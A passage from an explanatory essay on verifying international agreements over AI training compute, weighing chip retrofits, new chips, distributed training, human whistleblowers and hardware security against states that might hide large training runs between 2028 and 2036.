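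The argument is also stronger for export controls than for the reference agreement. A country that wants to impose a function on unwilling buyers needs control over the supply. Under an agreement both governments had accepted, China could require the function in chips from Chinese factories, and the United States could require it of its own companies. If manufacturing spread more widely, though, inspectors would have more factories to watch, and third countries could make chips without the function.

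Ansari's other two trends would also make retrofits less effective. Better algorithms let a smaller hidden cluster do the same damage, and better distributed training methods let developers spread a run over many sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and the computers training one such model, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the largest runs. If they can, taps on a few large halls will miss much of the relevant training, whoever makes the chips.

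### If AI research is automated first

Governments may want an agreement most urgently when AI systems can do most AI research themselves, because progress could then speed up sharply. Forecasters disagree widely about when that will happen, so it helps to consider what each schedule would have delivered by several possible dates.

If an agreement came at the end of 2028, inspectors would have chip counts, cameras, intelligence reports and the results of an attack on 16 accelerators. New chips would have been available for six months at most. If it came at the end of 2032, retrofits would probably be operating in many declared halls, but new chips would be widespread only if development had gone as fast as Aarne and colleagues think possible. By 2036, both retrofits and new chips could be in place if work had started promptly and no serious flaw had forced a redesign.

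An agreement that began on the earliest date would therefore depend heavily on evidence from people, which automation weakens. Interviews and whistleblower programmes draw on the hundreds of people behind a large model, and Baker and colleagues warn that this number could fall as AI systems take over engineering. They expect some people to remain, such as managers, data centre builders and repair staff, and people who oversee the models. But a government could more easily find 20 loyal managers than several hundred loyal engineers.

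### Whether assurance against a state is possible

All these schedules assume that the work will eventually succeed. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, rejects the idea that governments can control AI computing separately from other computing. He considers it just distributed computing, so governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which he thinks is at best unrealistic. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature and concedes that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade. Mueller's argument is strongest against attempts to control every computer. A treaty that covers only the largest runs needs much less control, as long as those runs still take thousands of specialised chips.

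There are also doubts about the hardware. One expert told Baker and colleagues that security researchers had broken every hardware security module, a device dedicated to protecting keys, that they had got hold of. However, Petrie and Aarne believed that nobody had publicly broken the four certified modules, although few people may have tried. In 2020 a graduate student using a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high certification.

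The iPhone is a more hopeful example. In the early and mid-2010s, users often removed Apple's software restrictions with publicly known methods. By 2024, those methods worked only on phones whose operating systems had not been updated for several years. So a rich company can greatly improve a product's security, but this took Apple most of a decade against opponents who were mostly hobbyists and small teams.

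Those who think partial assurance would be enough do not expect any device to stop a state. Ansari wants tampering to leave evidence, and Baker and colleagues want several largely independent layers, so that a cheat has to defeat all of them. Three independent layers that each had a 50% chance of catching a violation would together catch it 87.5% of the time. The figure would be lower if one trick defeated several layers, as a small, loyal team could defeat both interviews and a whistleblower programme.

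That view is persuasive for a treaty meant to give warning, because a state that expects a seven-in-eight chance of being caught has good reason not to cheat. It is weaker for an agreement that cannot survive a single violation. It also holds only for a limited time, since Baker and colleagues think that devices outside the chip suit the earlier years of an agreement, because the devices' margins of error matter more as AI needs less computing.

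Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, and retrofits installed in 2030 cannot account for 10% of a hall's work. By 2033, that 10% could produce what took 80% of the hall in 2030. The governments would need more precise checks, a lower threshold or better defences against the models by then. New chips might still be only partway to widespread use, since 2033 falls in the middle of the period when they might become widespread.
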